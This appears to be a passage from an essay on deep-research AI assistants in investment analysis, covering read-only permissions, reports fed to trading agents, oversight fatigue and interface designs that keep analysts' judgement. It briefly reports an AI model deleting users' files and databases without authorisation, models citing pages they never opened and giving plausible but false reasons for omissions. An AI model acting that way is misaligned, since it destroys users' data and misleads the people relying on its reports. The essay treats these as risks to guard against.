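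Whether the assistant can only read also depends on the mode the user chooses. Deep research is one item on a ChatGPT menu, and OpenAI also sells ChatGPT Work, which can complete tasks on websites. If the analyst asks for the same report in a mode that can act, the assistant is no longer limited to reading, even if the report looks the same.

OpenAI's rule doesn't cover other companies' products. Google's assistants for developers can connect to private data through the Model Context Protocol, which supports tools that write as well as tools that read, so a connected assistant may or may not be limited to reading. Perplexity, which offers a research mode, released a browser called Comet in July 2025 that can act on websites. Anthropic sells its Claude models both for research reports and as agents that edit files. A fund comparing these products should find out which tools the assistant has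 during a research session, whether any of them can write, and whether code it runs can reach the internet.

Scheduled runs are a smaller step away from human control. Google suggests that analysts have due diligence reports prepared overnight, which doesn't require the assistant to buy anything or send messages. But an analyst who is asleep can't correct the plan if the assistant misunderstands her question, or stop it if it starts searching for the wrong company.

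The model behind a product can also change while the product's permissions stay the same. ChatGPT's deep research uses the latest model by default, and a more capable model may use a permitted tool in ways its developers didn't foresee. A fund that has had a year of reports without incident can't assume that the same limits will contain the next model.

### When another agent reads the report

Even if an assistant can only read and report, the decision stays with a person only if a person receives the report. The version of deep research for developers can run in the background and notify another program when it finishes. That program could be an agent with a trading account. If the assistant reports that a company's shares are attractive and the agent buys them, the assistant has stayed within its permissions, but the two systems have together made and carried out the decision.

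An overstated conclusion might also do more damage when an agent, rather than an analyst, receives the report. An analyst may doubt the claim that the customer will renew, but an agent given only the report may treat the claim as fact unless someone has told it to check the sources.

A fund with no plan to remove its analyst might still begin by having the agent prepare an order for her to approve, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that such arrangements make the person they depend on less able to supervise. Users have to pursue their own goals while supervising the agent, which produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them. After many requests for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

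Like Parasuraman and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues expect the user's judgement to weaken from lack of practice. Developers may make the problem worse if they treat the user's approval as a sign of success in training. A tired analyst who approves any confident summary would be rewarding the system for summaries that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

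The earlier example of 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, shows how the fund could end up removing its analyst. If she is careful and catches 15 of the wrong ones, five get through. If months of approving recommendations reduce her to catching two, 18 get through, and removing her would raise that to only 20. Her manager might reasonably conclude that she adds little, although the approval process made her less useful. This adds to the economic pressure that critics of tool AI had predicted.

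Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that following a plan as it unfolds is much harder than evaluating a document. This difference favours deep research assistants, because a report doesn't change while the analyst reads it and nothing happens if she puts it aside until morning. The advantage disappears if the report is only an input to an agent she supervises.

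Their position paper draws on earlier automation research and on newer studies and personal accounts of AI agents, many of them about programming. It includes no experiment on research reports, so it explains why a fund might drift towards automatic decisions but doesn't show how many funds have done so.

The clearest deployed examples combine finding information and acting on it in one product. ChatGPT agent can look for options and then act on a website in the same session, though OpenAI's permission requests are supposed to keep the user involved. Mitchell and colleagues describe agent systems in which separate components plan, execute and evaluate, and they warn that important information can be lost between components before a person sees any output. In one study they cite, experienced developers assumed that a coding agent's plan accurately described what it would do.

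There are few clear public examples of a finished research report going to a separate agent that then spends money without anyone's approval. Companies have little reason to publicise such arrangements, so the shortage of examples is weak evidence that nobody uses them. The technical steps are ordinary enough that a fund could build one without a new product from OpenAI or Google.

### What a read-only limit removes

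Confining assistants to reading still has some value despite these problems. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) says that several developers reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without authorisation. The page is partly AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views, so the reports need confirmation. But permissions can prevent this kind of harm, because a model that can read a database but not change it can't delete it, even if it misunderstands the request.

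The table assumes that software enforces the limit on every app and website the assistant can reach, and that the servers behind its tools do only what they are described as doing.

| Possible harm | Does a read-only limit remove it? |
|---|---|
| Emailing the seller the analyst's notes | Yes |
| Deleting or altering the fund's files | Yes |
| Buying the shares or signing a contract | Yes |
| Revealing a private fact in a search query | No, but separate runs for public and private material greatly reduce the risk |
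| Reading confidential files that the task doesn't require | No, but a narrower account can |
| Forcing a way into someone else's server | Only with limits on the requests it can send |
| Giving bad advice | No |
| Prompting another agent to act on the report | No |

The harms in the first three rows can be large and hard to reverse. If an assistant can't send email, the fund doesn't have to rely on the analyst to notice a faulty request for approval to send one. The main advantage of permissions over human supervision is that they work equally well when the analyst is tired.

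Confining the assistants to reading also makes the remaining harms easier to inspect. The developers' version returns a list of the searches, page visits, code runs and server calls behind each report. OpenAI says that it logs all calls to connected apps for business customers of ChatGPT. An inspector looking for a leak could search the outgoing queries for the fund's name, the price or a client's name. Reading sixty queries at twenty seconds each would take twenty minutes. With an agent that can act, she would also have to find out what it changed in every system it used and whether anyone could undo it.

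Records help only if someone looks at them. OpenAI's security team found the Medicare intrusion only because the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face had prompted a wider review, and had documented it by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. Services Australia had not noticed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the October hearing that the breach might never have become known if the company had not emailed the agency. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

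A fund with a few hundred reports a year has far less to check, and it could review the log of every run that used private documents. But an inspector who finds the $47 million figure in last night's queries can't undo the disclosure. For a secret of that kind, the fund would be safer keeping the notes out of any run that can reach the web.

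## Whether design can give the decision back to the reader

Permissions can stop an assistant from sending an email or placing an order, but they don't affect what the analyst does with its report. That depends partly on how the page presents the report. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted imperfect information automation on condition that users can still get at the raw data. A link after every sentence seems to meet that condition, though it helps little if hardly anyone opens the links. Researchers have tried designs that put the evidence closer to the reader, and others that withhold the conclusion until the reader has done some thinking.

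### Putting the passage beside the claim

The analyst's report says the largest customer will renew its contract, and it links to a company statement. On a redesigned page, the company's remark that the talks are going well would appear next to that sentence. The analyst could see at a glance that the report had overstated what the company said.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect this to help, arguing that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. If having the passages on the page cut the time to check each claim from five minutes to one, the analyst could check a 60-claim report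 in one hour instead of five.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested what people do when they can open the evidence on the same page as an AI system's verdict. They showed 208 online participants eight claims from fact-checking websites. One was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, the system gave a verdict of true or false and a figure for its certainty. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

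Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The researchers report that in earlier experiments with links to outside pages, only 10 to 28 per cent clicked. Yet even with the evidence one click away, participants in this study used 36 per cent of the wrong verdicts. They used 73 per cent of the correct ones, so they could often tell the two apart.

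The layout may not explain all of the increase in opening documents, because participants were asked to judge the AI system and had only two documents to read per claim. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how many more wrong verdicts they would have accepted without it.

Some participants also received a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's certainty. Only 55 to 57 per cent of them opened all the documents, compared with 83 per cent of those without an explanation, although they did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. A research report resembles a long written explanation, so the analyst may open fewer documents than the headline figure suggests.

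Participants complained that the researchers had removed the names of the sources. Some took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. The analyst's page should therefore give the author and date of each passage. It should also include the surrounding text, because an assistant could quote only the sentence in a filing that supports its claim.

Some products already show evidence in the same window. Warren and colleagues give the research tool Consensus and the double-check feature in Google's Gemini as examples. OpenAI's deep research can cite a particular passage, so the analyst doesn't have to search for it, but she still has to open the source.

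### Making the filter visible

The assistant could list the sources it considered and rejected, with a reason for each, because a passage beside each claim can't show readers which sources the report left out. The list would make the assistant's filtering more like the highlighting that Parasuraman and colleagues preferred.

Academic reviews often work this way. Raees and Papangelis began their review of research on AI advice with 729 search results and kept 22 studies. They published their exclusion rules, including one that removed work that had not been peer reviewed. A reader who thinks recent unreviewed work is important can see that it is missing and look for it.

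The analyst's list might include the trade magazine (behind a paywall), an anonymous forum post about the largest customer (unreliable) and the lawsuit settlement (too small to matter). She could buy the magazine in a few minutes. If her fund avoids companies that get sued, she could also object that the settlement matters despite its size.

But an assistant that reads hundreds of pages would produce a very long list of rejections, and the magazine could get lost among duplicates and irrelevant news. Putting the most important rejections first would help, but the assistant would then be filtering again. The list would also omit any page that never came up in its searches.

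The reasons could also be wrong, since a model asked why it dropped a source may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the omission. A software log of the pages the model opened would be more trustworthy. The log should separate those pages from ones that appeared only in search results, because Singha Roy and colleagues found that models often cite pages they haven't opened.

ChatGPT offers part of this remedy by showing its history of searches, but without the reasons. Experiments like Warren and colleagues' test how people use evidence they can see, so the results give little idea of whether a busy analyst would read a list of rejected sources.

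### Evidence for several options and no recommendation

Miller calls his alternative evaluative AI. The system gives evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) uses the example of a mark on a patient's skin. The system would rule out unlikely conditions, then list melanoma and other plausible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each.

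For the analyst, the sentence "The shares are attractive at this price" would give way to a table like this one.

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against | Chance of renewal needed to break even | The same, if losses count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at $50m | Four years of rising profits; shares cheap beside rivals' | $15m loss if the customer leaves | 60% | 75% |
| Offer $47m | Same company; loss falls to $12m | Seller may refuse | 48% | 65% |
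| Decline | No loss if the customer leaves | Gives up a $10m gain if the customer renews | – | – |

If p is the chance of renewal, buying at $50 million breaks even when 10p = 15(1 − p), so p is 60 per cent. If losses count double, the equation becomes 10p = 30(1 − p), and the break-even chance rises to 75 per cent.

An assistant can fill in this table without guessing how averse the fund is to losses or deciding how far to trust the magazine's unnamed source. The analyst makes both judgements. She also sees the option of a lower offer. But the assistant still chooses which options and evidence to present, so it keeps some influence over the decision.

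In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used word puzzles to test the idea on 290 people. Participants saw 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI help. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. One of these saw only the recommendation, one also saw an explanation, and one also had tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

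Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People given evidence but no recommendation took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. The earlier experiment by Le, Miller and colleagues did find a gain in accuracy, so it is unclear whether the extra time is worth it.

The groups did differ in the mistakes they made. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Those who saw only evidence kept roughly the same standard as people without AI. Participants who knew more about the task were better at it, but they too needed less evidence when they saw recommendations.

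Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily she says yes. If H is the share of real themes she accepts and F is the share of false ones, her ability is Z(H) − Z(F) and her threshold is −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]. Z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve.

Suppose an analyst approves 80 per cent of good purchases and 20 per cent of bad ones, which gives a threshold of 0. The largest fall in threshold in the experiment was 0.34, among people who saw a recommendation with an explanation. If her threshold fell that far and her ability stayed the same, she would approve about 88 per cent of good purchases and 31 per cent of bad ones. With equal numbers of good and bad purchases, her accuracy would fall only from 80 to about 79 per cent, but a fund that fears losses would care a great deal about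 the extra bad purchases.

A lower threshold isn't always worse. Participants without AI were very cautious about accepting a theme, so the recommendations may have corrected excessive caution. Word puzzles are also very different from company accounts. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) still describes the approach as a long-term research agenda.

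### Asking for a judgement first

Cognitive forcing makes people engage with a problem before they see the AI's answer. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions, in which people had to make their own decision first, wait for the answer, or ask to see it. People in these conditions relied less on wrong advice than those who received the answer with a simple explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

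According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, cognitive forcing also made people rely less on correct advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that participants often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

The analyst's page could show her the company's statement and the magazine's report, then ask for her estimate of the chance of renewal. Suppose she enters 55 per cent, and the assistant then shows its own estimate of 70. Buying breaks even at 60, so she learns that the decision to buy depends on how she resolves this disagreement. If she had seen 70 first, she might have thought it sounded about right and accepted it.

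Miller objects to forcing because the system still explains only its own answer. The analyst would avoid this problem if she made her estimate from the table of options, but she could also type any number to get past the question.

Newer tests have produced mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing on a task closer to a deep research run. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

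People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered "what if" questions, but not significantly fewer than the control group. They had the highest raw accuracy, but were less accurate than the control group after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. This is weak support for adding such questions to the plans that ChatGPT and Gemini show before a search.

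Trained professionals may not need to form their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's scored 82 per cent, and those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85 per cent, a difference that was not significant. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75 per cent.

Most research on AI advice includes a form of forcing. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered before they saw the AI's advice, so that researchers could tell whether they changed their minds. An analyst who opens a finished report may not have formed her own view yet, so these studies could underestimate how much she will rely on it.

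### Why an open recommendation may be easier to challenge

Removing the recommendation could make a report harder to argue with. A summary can influence a reader through its tone or its choice of facts, as the summaries of product reviews did, without giving her a conclusion to dispute. Suppose instead that a report recommends buying at $50 million and states that this assumes a 70 per cent chance of renewal, a sale within a year, and equal weight on gains and losses. An analyst whose fund counts losses double can see at once that the advice doesn't suit the fund.

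*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for open recommendations. After having five specialists rate the possible treatments, the researchers gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI system did well for sepsis patients overall but poorly on complex cases like these.

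| What the AI system showed | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| Nothing | 47.1% | – |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did much better than they would have by following it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away, such as a little more fluid, and these adjustments tended to be better than choices further away. Some said the advice made them reconsider the patient. Several who saw multiple options found them confusing.

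The only significant difference in results was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid. No kind of advice did significantly better than having no AI. Physicians moved towards the recommended treatment about as much when it was poor as when it was good. The lists showed only which treatments the model recommended or advised against, not the evidence for and against each that Miller wants. A physician who has treated many sepsis patients can probably correct bad advice more easily than an analyst who is new to a company.

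*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI summary of the patient's condition with the same kind of summary plus a recommendation. In simulated emergencies, 35 clinicians decided whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. With the recommendation, their odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but the difference between the two designs was not significant.

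The recommendation may explain only part of the higher accuracy. It appeared at the end of each case, and clinicians had often settled on an answer by then. Of the final answers they gave before that point, 64 per cent were correct in cases that were due to show a recommendation and 55 per cent in cases with only a summary. Yet clinicians should have been seeing the same kind of display in both sets of cases up to then.

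The timing suggests a way to combine the designs. Several clinicians said that a recommendation that contradicted their first decision made them stop and think. The analyst's page could show the table of options, have her enter an estimate, and then give a recommendation with its assumptions. This would stay within the 2000 paper's limit for risky decisions. Neither medical experiment was designed to test whether stating the assumptions helps, so that part of the case rests on argument.

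### What the extra effort is worth

All of these designs give the analyst back some of the work she wanted the assistant to do. An extra hour makes sense for a $50 million purchase but not for a pair of headphones, so a product could turn these steps on only when a user says the stakes are high.

Users may not ask for the designs that help them most. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, though those who were given them accepted more faulty drafts than those who looked for assumptions. Among the physicians who saw treatments to avoid, 23 said they would rather see what to do. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, note that forcing and source links have reduced overreliance in earlier research, but have often lowered usability or satisfaction too. A developer guided by satisfaction scores could easily remove a useful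 safeguard.

Keeping a person's judgement can also reduce accuracy. The *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* found that clinicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2 per cent of kidney cases without AI and 57.5 per cent with it. The AI model alone did so in 77.1 per cent. The AI rarely turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so the clinicians lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. The sepsis physicians, by contrast, would have made much worse decisions if they had obeyed the system. A fund has to know whether its analysts would do better or worse by following the AI before it can say what their judgement is worth. Even then, the purchase differs from a diagnosis, which has a right answer, because it depends partly on how averse the fund is to a loss.

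Evaluative AI and cognitive forcing remain mostly laboratory designs, but the analyst can imitate both with current products. She can ask for the break-even figures and the evidence for and against each option (buying, offering less or declining), without a recommendation. She can also write down her own estimate of the chance of renewal before she reads the assistant's. But nothing on the page requires either step, so she has to remember them even on a rushed evening.
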